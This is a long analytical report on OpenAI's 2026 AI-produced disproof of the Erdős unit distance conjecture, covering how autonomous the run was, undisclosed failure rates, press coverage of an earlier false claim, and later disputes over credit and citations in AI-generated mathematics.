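Timothy Gowers uses a fairly precise version in the companion paper. He writes that AI solved the problem with "no human intervention once it had been trained" and someone had given it the problem. On this reading, people may choose the question and edit the answer, but they may not help in between. OpenAI's own account fits this narrow meaning and rules out the wider one:

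| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Posing the question | Erdős, in 1946 |
| Choosing it for the test | OpenAI, as one of a collection of Erdős problems |
| Writing the prompt | An AI system |
| Finding the proof | The internal model |
| First verdict on the answer | An AI grading pipeline |
| Confirming the proof | OpenAI's staff, then outside mathematicians |
| Writing the published paper | People, with the help of AI |

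Liam Price had already got a solution to Problem 1196 from a single prompt that spring, so autonomy in the narrow sense was not new in May. The disproof was new because the problem was famous. Daniel Litt's view in the companion paper is consistent with this. He calls the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he finds "exciting in itself", and not just as a sign of what may come.

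### The prompt and the one-shot answer

OpenAI prints the whole prompt in the paper that contains the AI proof. The prompt defines the largest number of unit distances among n points, and the model had to prove or disprove that this number is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C. Partial progress, such as an upper bound slightly better than n^(4/3), would not count, although OpenAI adds that any such bound would be a major advance. The prompt does not mention number fields or indicate which answer is correct.

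The prompt may still have helped a little, because it explicitly offers a disproof as one of two acceptable outcomes, and the first hint on Gowers's list was to look for a counterexample. On the other hand, the model only had to refute Erdős's 1946 bound, and its proof also refutes the weaker form of the conjecture.

Bloom's explanation of why people had missed the construction helps to divide the credit. A good mathematician would have had to do four unlikely things:

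- spend significant time on the conjecture
- seriously try to disprove it
- believe that other number fields were worth exploring at length
- know enough class field theory to see that existing results could finish the argument

OpenAI did the first by giving the model the problem and part of the second through the prompt, and the model did the rest.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that deciding to look for a counterexample was a large part of the difficulty. She believes that if someone had assembled experts like the nine a month earlier to find one, they would have succeeded in about the time the nine spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman's failed search counts somewhat against her view, though he worked on the problem only briefly.

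In a footnote to the companion paper, Alon and colleagues write that the internal model first generated the proof "in one shot", and that people then refined the exposition "through human interactions with Codex". "One shot" presumably means that the model gave the complete proof in a single answer, without anyone pointing out errors or suggesting a next step. That would not rule out earlier failed attempts at the same problem. OpenAI does not report how many runs came before the successful one, or whether it had tried other prompts.

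Bloom warns readers not to overlook that OpenAI's researchers and the outside mathematicians "significantly improved" the proof afterwards. The model's proof was already valid, so the improvements don't diminish the model's role in finding it, but they do make the published paper a joint product. OpenAI describes the paper as a "human-edited exposition".

### The rewritten chain of thought

OpenAI printed the model's final answer in full, but the model's reasoning is harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is a "rewritten summary", according to its abstract. OpenAI does not explain in the abstract who or what rewrote the reasoning, or how much of it is missing.

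According to the summary, the model first looks for a loophole in the wording of the question and finds none. It then tries simple constructions. One takes d arrows of length one, pointing in different directions, and adds up every subset of them. This gives 2^d points, each one unit away from d others. For d = 20, that is about a million points with 10.5 million unit distances, fewer than the 15.3 million that Erdős's grid gives for a million points. The model also tries roots of unity, which are complex numbers with some power equal to 1, and powers of (3 + 4i)/5, but neither beats the grid.

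The model's reasoning changes direction at the observation that the points of a best possible arrangement can always have algebraic coordinates, perhaps of enormous degree. Its earlier reasoning treated this as a nuisance, but now treats it as a possible source of counterexamples. The model's conclusion is "Number fields deserve a closer look".

Arul Shankar was struck by how much of the reasoning went into attempts at a counterexample, given that most experts believed the conjecture. He writes that the model ran through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, which it then worked out quite methodically. His description makes it more plausible that the model found the construction itself. But he and the other outside mathematicians had only an edited version of the reasoning, which doesn't show how long the model spent on each idea or which dead ends the editing removed. The public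 has to rely on OpenAI for the claim that nobody intervened during the run.

### The success-rate chart

After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. The announcement charts how often they succeeded. *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026), a blog post from the following day, gives the highest rate as 48 per cent and concludes that the result "is not a fluke".

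For this one problem, that seems right. If each attempt succeeds 48 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 86 per cent, so nobody would need to pick the proof out of thousands of wrong answers. But 48 per cent is the top of the range, and the original run may have used less computation and been luckier. OpenAI also reports the success rate of "our models", so the 48 per cent figure may belong to a different model from the one that first found the proof.

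The chart cannot show how likely the model is to solve a new problem. OpenAI chose this problem because the model had already solved it, so the reruns measure only how reliably the model can solve it again.

A later test shows how much those two numbers can differ. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, one attempt at each of their 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. It solved two of them, Problems 74 and 126. Across all their tests of these two problems, with varying budgets, it solved Problem 74 in six out of six attempts and Problem 126 in four out of four. A chart for either problem would have shown 100 per cent, but the model solved 3 per cent of the whole set.

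Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five. Adamczewski and Bloom had the model try 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

### The uncounted failures

For its May 2026 result, OpenAI has not disclosed how many Erdős problems its collection contained, how many the model failed to solve, or how much the test cost.

OpenAI also withheld the model's name, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The announcement describes it only as a new general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor equipped with a program for searching through proof strategies. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson identifies it as GPT-5.5 Pro. He is probably mistaken, because users of Bloom's site were already working with GPT-5.5 Pro the day after the announcement,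 while Quanta Magazine says the model behind the disproof was not available to the public.

The number of failures matters because an AI system that works through a whole list of open problems will usually fail on much of it, and readers can't tell how much from one success. Litt writes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some portion of them, whereas human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply. He doesn't present this as a fault, and thinks the extra attention to problems may help people decide where to direct their own. Google DeepMind had published a count of failures for its 700 problems the previous winter.

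Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions without such a count "a numerator without a denominator". They list five weaknesses in the usual evidence about AI and open problems, four of them from Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The May announcement does well on one, the unknown extent of human guidance, because OpenAI published the prompt and the unedited answer, but it does badly on two others, unreported failures and undisclosed costs.

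The unseen false proofs Wood warns about are a worse kind of failure than giving up on a problem. Both waste computing time, but a convincing false proof also wastes the time of whoever has to find the error.

An invented example shows why the missing number matters. Suppose one company's model tries 10 famous problems and solves one, while another company's model tries 500 and also solves one. Both companies announce a correct proof, and the announcements look the same. If 1 in 10 and 1 in 500 are the models' true success rates and each model tries 20 new problems of similar difficulty, the first has about an 88 per cent chance of solving at least one, and the second about 4 per cent.

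Suppose that every failed attempt in the original tests ended in a false proof, and that both companies used the same AI grader, which passes all correct proofs and 2 per cent of false ones. An answer that passed would be correct about 85 per cent of the time at the first company but only 9 per cent of the time at the second, where about ten false proofs would pass along with the correct one.

### Why the theorem stands anyway

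A correct proof of a famous problem is correct whatever the failure rate on other problems. Unreported failures are a serious issue in statistics because if researchers test enough useless drugs, one will eventually look effective by chance. A proof that people have checked step by step does not have this weakness, so 499 failures on other problems would not make the unit distance construction any less valid.

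The evidence that the disproof is correct has also grown stronger since May. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions a Lean version of 1.2 million lines. It is that long mainly because it proves from first principles a deep result that the original paper could cite. This suggests it does not rely on the unproved assumptions in the earlier Lean versions.

Human mathematicians don't publish lists of their failures either. Tsimerman described his unsuccessful search for a counterexample only after the model had found one. A theorem's reputation doesn't suffer because its author spent years on other problems without success.

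The reply defends the theorem, but OpenAI's announcement also argues that the same abilities would be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, and that AI is about to take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research". How soon that happens, and at what cost, depends partly on how often the models succeed. Wrong answers are also harder to weed out in many of those fields than in mathematics, so a high failure rate would do more damage there.

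### Disclosure after May

OpenAI does not seem to have filled these gaps over the summer. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports that on 1 August the company announced results on ten more problems, three of them originally from Erdős. A month later Epoch AI still complained that the most impressive results came from inside AI companies, which "have not disclosed much about the experiments" behind them.

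The closest public substitute for the missing rate is GPT-6 Astra's result. It solved two of 68 problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom translate into an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. This is at best a rough guide to the model OpenAI used in May, because Bloom chose the 68 problems for their difficulty and GPT-6 Astra had to write each proof in Lean within its budget. The May model only had to write about three pages of ordinary mathematics.

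## How press and mathematicians recalled October in May 2026

Reporters had good reason for caution in May 2026 because people at OpenAI had posted a false claim about Erdős problems in October 2025. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the companion paper by Alon and colleagues mentions those posts, even though Bloom contributed to the paper.

Scrutinizing a claim means demanding evidence for it and asking questions whose answers could count against it. Recalling October's embarrassment gives readers a reason to be careful, but it isn't scrutiny. A reporter does some of the checking for readers by asking a number theorist whether the proof works, or by counting the distances in OpenAI's diagram again.

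### Eight reports

TechCrunch recalled the October claim straight away, in a passage that Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reprints. It quotes Weil's post, explains that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature, and concludes that OpenAI apparently "didn't make the same mistake twice". As evidence it cites the companion paper and names three contributors: Noga Alon, Melanie Matchett Wood and Bloom, who had criticized Weil in October.

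Two other reports follow TechCrunch's account so closely that they probably drew on it. In the eWeek article *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Shein (2026) repeats TechCrunch's small misquotation of Weil, which omits "just" from "GPT-5 just found solutions". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* names the same three mathematicians as TechCrunch, in the same order, and the same two critics, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. If both did rely on TechCrunch, the three reports count as little more than one independent reminder of October.

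Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* says Bubeck deleted his "initial post", but he deleted a later one. It also leaves out Weil's deletion. Smithsonian Magazine gives the fullest and most accurate account, including Bloom's explanation of what "open" means on his site.

Three reports do not mention OpenAI's October 2025 claim: Scientific American's, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* (which Ars Technica also ran), and Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

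| Outlet | October | Accuracy about October | Bloom's new role as evidence | Questions or checks of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch | Recalled | Good, with a word missing from Weil's post | Yes | Hedged with "claims" |
| eWeek | Recalled | Good, with the same word missing | Yes | None |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Recalled | Fair; GPT-5 "reproduced" solutions that it had in fact located | Yes | None |
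| Live Science | Recalled | Fair; muddles the deletions | By implication | Told readers where to find the prompt |
| Smithsonian Magazine | Recalled | Very good | Yes | Asked what OpenAI had withheld |
| Scientific American | Left out | – | No | Interviewed three outside mathematicians and three at OpenAI |
| Understanding AI | Left out | – | No | Recounted the distances in OpenAI's diagram |
| Physics World | Left out | – | No | Interviewed Bloom and an AI engineer |

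These eight reports are a sample of the coverage, which also included articles in the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. Of the eight, the outlets that recalled October mostly did little checking, and the two that did the most checking didn't mention it. Eight reports are too few to support a strong conclusion, but they show that mentioning October is a poor sign of scrutiny.

Joseph Howlett left the October claim out of his Scientific American report, but he had not necessarily forgotten it. He had described Sawhney and Sellke's literature search in February. He may have thought a mistake about old papers had no bearing on a proof that experts could read for themselves. Still, he wrote that members of the OpenAI team had "made headlines recently for using AI to solve" lesser Erdős problems. That is true of Problem 848, but their biggest headlines had been about ten problems that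 other people had solved.

Quanta Magazine's long history of Bloom's site, published in August, doesn't mention the mistake an OpenAI vice president made in October 2025. This omission is harder to understand, because the article covers that autumn in some detail and describes a less basic mistake from that Christmas, when Kevin Barreto, then barely known, took a rediscovery for a new solution.

### What the checking turned up

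Kai Williams, who wrote the Understanding AI article, found that OpenAI had not chosen the best spacing for the grid in its illustration. The diagram shows a 16 × 16 grid in which points √65 grid steps apart count as one unit apart. That gives 912 unit distances, but using points 5 steps apart gives 976. A circle of radius 5 centered on a grid point passes through 12 grid points, compared with 16 for radius √65, but in such a small grid more of the larger circle's points fall outside the edge.

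The slip does not affect the proof. Williams also drew a small set of points built in a similar way to the AI's construction. It has 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid with 1,296 points has 7,632. Readers could see from this that the new method gives fewer unit distances than the old one at any size one can draw. OpenAI did not point this out in its announcement.

He also reported that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, had got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. This matters because anyone could use GPT-5.5, but only OpenAI could test its internal model. The hint may have helped a lot, though, because by Timothy Gowers's measure of difficulty, even a short hint can save an enormous amount of searching.

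In interviews, Bubeck described the result more modestly than the announcement had. He told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". In Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, he adds that the proof "isn't exactly the spark of genius that we see sometimes in mathematics". In October 2025, he had described a set of literature searches as the start of a scientific revolution.

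Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the model had probably been lucky to find a case where experts had tried and missed something, but he guessed that such cases would turn out to be "actually not that rare". Will Sawin similarly told Gizmodo, in an interview quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, that humans had not come up with the idea but could have.

### The argument from Bloom

Several reports imply that OpenAI's second claim must be sound because Bloom, who criticised the first, supports it. *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) comes closest to saying so outright. It contrasts Bloom's public correction in October with his place among the nine authors in May, and concludes that "the second result was verified and the first was not".

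The argument needs three premises:

- Bloom would object if OpenAI's claim were wrong.
- He was in a position to know whether it was wrong.
- His support covers the same claim that readers take it to cover.

In October, Bloom publicly contradicted an OpenAI vice president within hours. That is good evidence that he was willing to challenge the company, and nothing suggests that he had become less willing by May. He objected in October to how OpenAI staff described the search, but he called the search itself useful and impressive. He seems to have applied the same standard both times, so it is misleading to describe him as a hostile critic who changed sides.

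Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of error in question. Bloom was unusually well placed to spot a rediscovery, because he keeps the list and had studied the history of this problem. His field, arithmetic combinatorics, lies between number theory and combinatorics. It is close to the subject of the disproof but distinct from the theory of class field towers, which the disproof relies on. By the end of May he had helped to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers with related methods, so he clearly understood the approach well by then, but most of the reports that relied on him had come out earlier.

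A rough calculation shows how much October adds to the weight of Bloom's support. If an admirer of OpenAI would endorse 90 per cent of its sound results and 30 per cent of its unsound ones, his support triples the odds that a result is sound. If Bloom would endorse 80 per cent of the sound results and only 4 per cent of the unsound ones, his support multiplies the odds by 20.

These figures are invented, but they show that the value of Bloom's support depends mainly on how rarely he would endorse something unsound. October is evidence that he would rarely endorse a rediscovery as a new result. It is much weaker evidence of how often he would miss a gap in a proof, because he had no new proof to check then.

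The third premise is the weakest. Bloom spends only one sentence of his remarks on whether the proof is correct. His remarks are strong evidence that the result was new and important, but weaker evidence on the details of the number theory. He had to rely on OpenAI, like everyone else, to know whether the model worked without human help.

Korbonits's contrast between a verified and an unverified result also misdescribes October. The ten solutions were correct, so checking the mathematics again would not have shown that Weil's claim was false. That required checking when the solutions had appeared and who had written them.

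Some readers of the May reports made a mistake similar to Weil's in October. Weil had taken Bloom's label "open" as proof that nobody had solved the problems, when it meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. The readers in May took Bloom's part in the companion paper as proof that everything in OpenAI's announcement was right, though Bloom had been careful both times about what he claimed.

Accounts of October lost detail as the story spread. *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, mentions that Bloom had publicly criticised OpenAI's earlier statements about Erdős problems, but does not explain what was wrong with them. Readers learn that a critic now takes the company's result seriously, but not that his criticism was about novelty, the point on which his opinion carries most weight.

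### October's questions, asked again

In October the decisive question was whether someone had already published the solutions. Hardly anyone asked this in public about the unit distance disproof. A Slashdot commenter called JoshuaZ, who says he is a mathematician in a closely related area, explained that the problem comes up in some undergraduate courses, so he saw no chance that a solution had sat unnoticed in an obscure journal. With Problem 1196, he wrote, one could still wonder whether a solution had been hidden in the model's training data, though he thought this extremely unlikely.

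He had also bet another mathematician that no AI-discovered result would appear in any of three leading journals before 2028, and he now expected to lose.

Another commenter made a weaker objection, that a company trying thousands of problems will find some for which everything was "already there but nobody put it together". He thereby accepted that the result was new and disputed only how much credit the model deserved. JoshuaZ answered that the model's argument had several deeply clever steps, and that he himself had worked on hundreds of problems and succeeded with perhaps five or six, so by the same reasoning his own theorems would be luck too.

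Korbonits looked for signs of retrieval in OpenAI's rewritten chain of thought, which he considers hard to fake. He points to the passage where the model first introduces the idea of a field of high degree in which a fixed prime splits completely into suitable factors. The model immediately tests the idea against the known upper bound of n^(4/3), using 2 and 5 as examples. Tao's rough formula shows why this is a sensible test. It gives an exponent of 2 for the prime 2 and about 1.43 for the prime 5, both above 4/3, so such fields cannot exist for primes that small.

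A model recalling a finished proof would have been unlikely to try this, so the passage is some evidence that the model worked out the argument itself. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the unedited reasoning, because whoever rewrote it already knew how it ended.

People also asked, as they had in October, who had confirmed the claim. One Slashdot commenter wanted a thorough review before calling anything proved, and recalled that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a serious mistake. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ended by calling it an open question whether the proof would survive years of verification. This caution was reasonable in the first days, but became much harder to justify after the first Lean version appeared on 28 May.

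Mathematicians also built a test, First Proof, that removes the ambiguity of the October claim. They gave AI systems questions whose answers they had found but not published, so a system could not find the answers by searching the literature. The organisers also know how many questions they asked.

Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that months after the February trial run, it remained unclear whether some of the submitted solutions were correct. For the next round, in June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson (2026) reports in the Washington Post article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that at least one of four AI systems solved seven of the ten problems. Johnson also discloses that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

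### Gary Marcus in October and May

Gary Marcus, one of the harshest critics of the October posts, wrote then that such an extraordinary claim "should have been vetted closely". His response to the May announcement, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, came the next day and does not mention October. He calls the result "clearly impressive" and doesn't suggest that it is old or wrong.

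He asks instead how OpenAI trained the model, what it cost to run, how it performs outside mathematics, and how many attempts had failed. "We have a numerator but not a denominator," he writes, months before Adamczewski and Bloom made the same complaint in almost the same words. These questions were real scrutiny because the answers could have weakened OpenAI's wider claims about research. They were also reasonable. Two days after the announcement, Google DeepMind reported that its own system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, and Quanta Magazine gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem.

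Marcus was less careful when he approvingly printed an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport wrote that professional mathematicians had picked the counterexample out of a long transcript of the model's reasoning. In fact the model wrote out the proof itself, so this error makes it look less capable. Newport also thought that Bloom had reviewed the full output, which makes the outside check look more thorough. The outside experts had only an edited version of the reasoning.

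Mathematicians disagreed about how much attention the result deserved. One who commented on Marcus's post said that most of his colleagues, including experts in algebraic number theory, thought it was about as difficult as earlier AI solutions and drew more attention because the problem was famous. A mathematician who once wrote a paper with Erdős gave the work more credit in a column for the Mathematical Association of America, writing that if a graduate student had done it, "they would now be a celebrity". Unlike critics of the October claim, neither doubted that the result was correct and new.

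### Credit, secrecy and unread proofs

By June, many of the doubts were no longer about whether OpenAI's claim was true. In the Science News article *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, Hulick (2026) accepts that the result is correct and presents it as a challenge to the mathematical norms of checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

Wood told Scientific American that a human who knew the related earlier work and did not credit it would be guilty of "professional malpractice". Weil's October post had made a cruder version of this mistake by crediting GPT-5 with theorems that Pommerenke and others had proved. In May the theorem was new and only some of its ingredients lacked credit, so the fault was smaller, but mathematicians have long cared about such omissions.

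In September a dispute over credit broke out that a literature search could not settle, because the earlier work was not yet in the literature. OpenAI had begun work on the open Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. Smithsonian magazine reports that the company later realised the rumours were about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

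Secrecy had hardly come up in October, when anyone could repeat the searches with ChatGPT. It became a central complaint in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which mathematicians and other scholars published on 2 June. The declaration had more than 2,300 signatories within two weeks. One of its authors, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told the New York Times that OpenAI had disclosed "nothing about the methods, human-written prompts, training data or computational resources consumed".

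Ochigame was right that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data or, apart from a chart without absolute costs, the computation. But Ochigame was wrong about the prompt, which an AI system had written and OpenAI had published. Smithsonian Magazine also wrongly reports that OpenAI did not release the model's original output, when the company held back only the full reasoning. Critics still had a good case, because nobody outside OpenAI could run the model.

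The declaration also warns against headlines about results that have not gone through the usual academic checks, and asks researchers to name the AI tools they used and cite the work those tools may have drawn on. The warning fits the October posts better than the May announcement, because OpenAI had shown the disproof to outside experts before publishing it, though no journal had reviewed it.

Worry about unread proofs had been growing before May. Castelvecchi's feature appeared the day after the announcement and doesn't mention the disproof. In it, Lauren Williams of Harvard says that AI can produce something convincing in which a mistake takes a long time to find, and that journal editors have "horror stories" about such submissions. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told the Washington Post that it takes "quite a lot of effort" to convince oneself that an AI proof is right because, in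 his view, the models don't write honestly.

Lean could do much of that work for readers. But according to Physics World, David Bessis, a former research mathematician, objects that people often cannot follow a proof written for a computer and so learn little from it. François Charton of AxiomMath replies that AI could also translate such proofs back into sketches that mathematicians can read.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the collection four days later in *On mass-produced math*. This time OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried, about 4,000. But it published the prompts for only ten results, so it was less open about prompts than it had been in May.

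Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, which left more than 200 without a full computer check. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. In May, nine mathematicians had written a companion paper about a single result.

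## Whether the October episode explains OpenAI's checks in May

Several reports in May suggested that OpenAI had learned its lesson from the October posts. This implies that OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the unit distance disproof because its staff had embarrassed the company seven months earlier. The order of events fits, but OpenAI might have arranged the same checks if Weil had never posted anything. The causal claim needs evidence that the people who handled the disproof had October in mind and would probably have been less careful without it. If OpenAI did learn something lasting, its later releases should show it too.

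### October and May compared

| | October posts | May announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Staff members' accounts on X | OpenAI's website |
| Who spoke | Weil, Bubeck and Sellke, under their own names | The company, with no named author |
| What the model had produced | References to published solutions of ten problems | A new disproof of one conjecture |
| Boldest wording | "previously unsolved" | "solved autonomously by AI" |
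| Outside review beforehand | None known | Several number theorists, Bloom and others |
| Evidence published at once | The numbers of the ten problems | The proof, the prompt, a second proof, outside comments and a summary of the reasoning |
| Correction of the main claim | Within hours, by Bloom | None |

The procedure clearly changed, but it is slightly unfair to compare informal messages in October with a formal publication in May. Particle.news attributed even the October correction to OpenAI in its headline, *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, although the known corrections came from Weil and Bubeck themselves.

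The May announcement is more like the paper OpenAI published in November 2025, five weeks after the posts. That paper described the same ten searches accurately, and outsiders such as Timothy Gowers contributed to it. Either OpenAI learned very quickly, or it was always more careful in its formal papers than its staff were on X.

OpenAI still made large claims in May, calling the disproof a "breakthrough" and the first of its kind. Outsiders had no way to confirm that the model had worked alone, but unlike in October, OpenAI published enough for experts to test the mathematical part of the claim.

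### Who could have applied the lesson

Three of the people behind the October posts also handled the disproof, and they almost certainly remembered the earlier episode. Sellke and Sawhney read the proof and asked Daniel Litt to check it, and Bubeck told Gowers about the result.

That does not show that the memory changed what they did, and none of them appears to have said publicly that it did. OpenAI's own accounts of its work omit the posts. For example, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) lists the company's earlier results in mathematics and science, from the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 to the November paper, but leaves out the October episode. A company has an obvious motive for not bringing up an embarrassment, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

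Weil, who wrote the worst of the October posts, left OpenAI in April 2026, about a month before the announcement, so he was not there to apply any lesson from October. His departure cannot explain much about why OpenAI avoided a similar blunder in May, because Bubeck, who had also deleted a post in October, was still there and giving interviews about the disproof. There is also no sign that Weil left because of his post, which he had corrected six months earlier.

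Anyone gathering experts on the problem would probably have thought of Bloom, because he knew its history so well. The October dispute, in which he corrected OpenAI, gave the company one more reason to ask him to take part in the companion paper. His part in the paper still looks like the clearest sign that the dispute influenced the checks in May.

### Why the disproof needed readers anyway

Litt's reading of the AI proof, OpenAI's most impressive precaution in May, guarded against a gap in a new argument. The October posts did not involve that risk because they were about old solutions. The precautions relevant to October's mistake were Bloom's knowledge of the problem's history and the companion paper's survey of related work.

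A claimed disproof of a famous conjecture would also have attracted expert readers within hours of being announced, so any company that cares about its reputation would have a strong reason to have experts read it before the announcement.

OpenAI was also corrected after posting results in February 2026, when it entered the trial round of First Proof, the test built on unpublished answers. It posted attempts at all ten questions on 14 February and thought that six were probably correct. Six days later it counted only five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), because the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had convinced it that its answer to problem 2 was wrong. It left that answer in its preprint with the other nine.

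A referee can catch that kind of mistake. OpenAI's staff had found an argument convincing, published it, and then learned from outsiders that it failed.

OpenAI also conceded that its February process was "not as clean as we would like". Staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They had asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented, and had passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they had picked the best of several attempts.

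OpenAI's account of the unit distance run differs on almost all of these points. OpenAI says that nobody guided the model and that outside experts saw the proof before the public did. In February it had told the First Proof organisers that it wanted to discuss "a more rigorous experiment and evaluation framework". James R. Lee, one of its researchers, said that the model then in training was meant mainly to reason more rigorously. No public statement ties the May checks to First Proof either, but the February failure explains the use of outside referees better than the October posts do.

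First Proof also showed how hard it is to rule out a rediscovery. Scientific American reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth problem turned out to exist already, despite the organisers' precautions.

Expectations outside the company were also changing. When Kevin Barreto posted the solution to Problem 728 in January, he included a Lean proof, and other people immediately searched for an earlier solution. Around the same time, Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* made a distinction Weil had missed, between cases in which AI made progress on its own and cases in which it pointed people to earlier work.

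Some of this concern predates the October posts. *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches* traces the Leiden Declaration to a conference in September 2025, after which 16 researchers spent eight months drafting it. Google DeepMind had not made a similar mistake, but its researchers still had people check Aletheia's answers and look for older solutions that winter. They may have learned from OpenAI's embarrassment, since the company's chief executive had commented on it.

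The October episode probably made OpenAI's staff more careful about calling a result new. But they would probably have shown the disproof to number theorists before announcing it even if the episode had never happened.

### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results found by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. They included solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the announcement came with 249 pages of manuscripts, model-written walkthroughs of the reasoning, and a complete Lean proof of every result. The first Lean version of the May disproof came from another company eight days later and assumed two theorems.

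According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten main files contain no "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean, and use only the three standard axioms. OpenAI also listed the twelve main statements, with the file and axioms for each. A mathematician can therefore check whether the Lean version proves the intended theorems by reading twelve statements instead of all the code.

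This was stronger evidence of correctness than OpenAI had offered in May. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* names no outside mathematician who had read the manuscripts. The company's staff prepared them with the model and took responsibility for their correctness. The trouble started over where the ideas in the proofs came from, which Lean does not check.

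OpenAI's original post said that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the blogger Simon Willison (2026) copied the same day. Specialists objected to this claim within days. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the two main cases.

One concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Astra's proof improves the best upper bound, using an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as new. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says he and a collaborator published the argument in 2016. He accused OpenAI of "running roughshod over the work of others" and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

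The other case concerns groups, which are sets whose elements combine according to certain rules, as whole numbers do under addition. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it faithfully in a particular way. Astra showed that not every group is. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned at first, but then found that the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

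The 2016 papers are roughly ten years old, so they hardly contradict "at least a decade". The 2019 paper does contradict it if the paper counts as progress on the problem. Fournier-Facio believes it does, and he thinks the two papers show that mathematicians had not reached a stalemate.

OpenAI then reworded the post to claim only that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem", without noting the change. The case uncomfortably resembles the one in October. Both times, OpenAI's staff made a sweeping statement about what other mathematicians had failed to do, and specialists knew of papers that contradicted it. Fournier-Facio believes that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, while "the big PR machine" wanted to sound impressive. In October, similarly, Sellke had written an accurate sentence and Weil turned it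 into a false one.

The August exaggeration was the smaller of the two, since Astra's theorems were new and GPT-5's ten solutions were not. Miller's charge goes further than the public evidence supports. Presenting an argument without its source is a fault, but it does not show that anyone left the source out on purpose, and Fournier-Facio's view of the mathematicians' intentions suggests the omission was not deliberate.

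An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards "generally expected of human mathematicians". OpenAI planned small updates to the paper that week. Miller's complaint was about credit, which the statement about correctness did not address. OpenAI writes in its post that "attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced", and uses this principle to explain why no human should claim to have written the proofs. The principle would also require naming the people whose ideas the model used.

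OpenAI had been warned about missing citations. Melanie Matchett Wood complained about them in May. According to Nature, Lauren Williams found an "egregious" lack of citations in every AI model's answers in First Proof's June round, especially on a problem that several models had solved by adapting people's solution to a similar one. If models regularly leave out their sources, someone has to add them before publication.

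In May, the nine mathematicians traced the main ingredients of the disproof to earlier papers within two weeks. Outside readers might have done the same in August. By relying on Lean, OpenAI improved its check on correctness but seems to have given up the check that was more relevant to its October mistake.

OpenAI also disclosed less about the experiment than it did in May. Willison considered the release fairly transparent, but he wanted to see the prompts and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without getting a solution.

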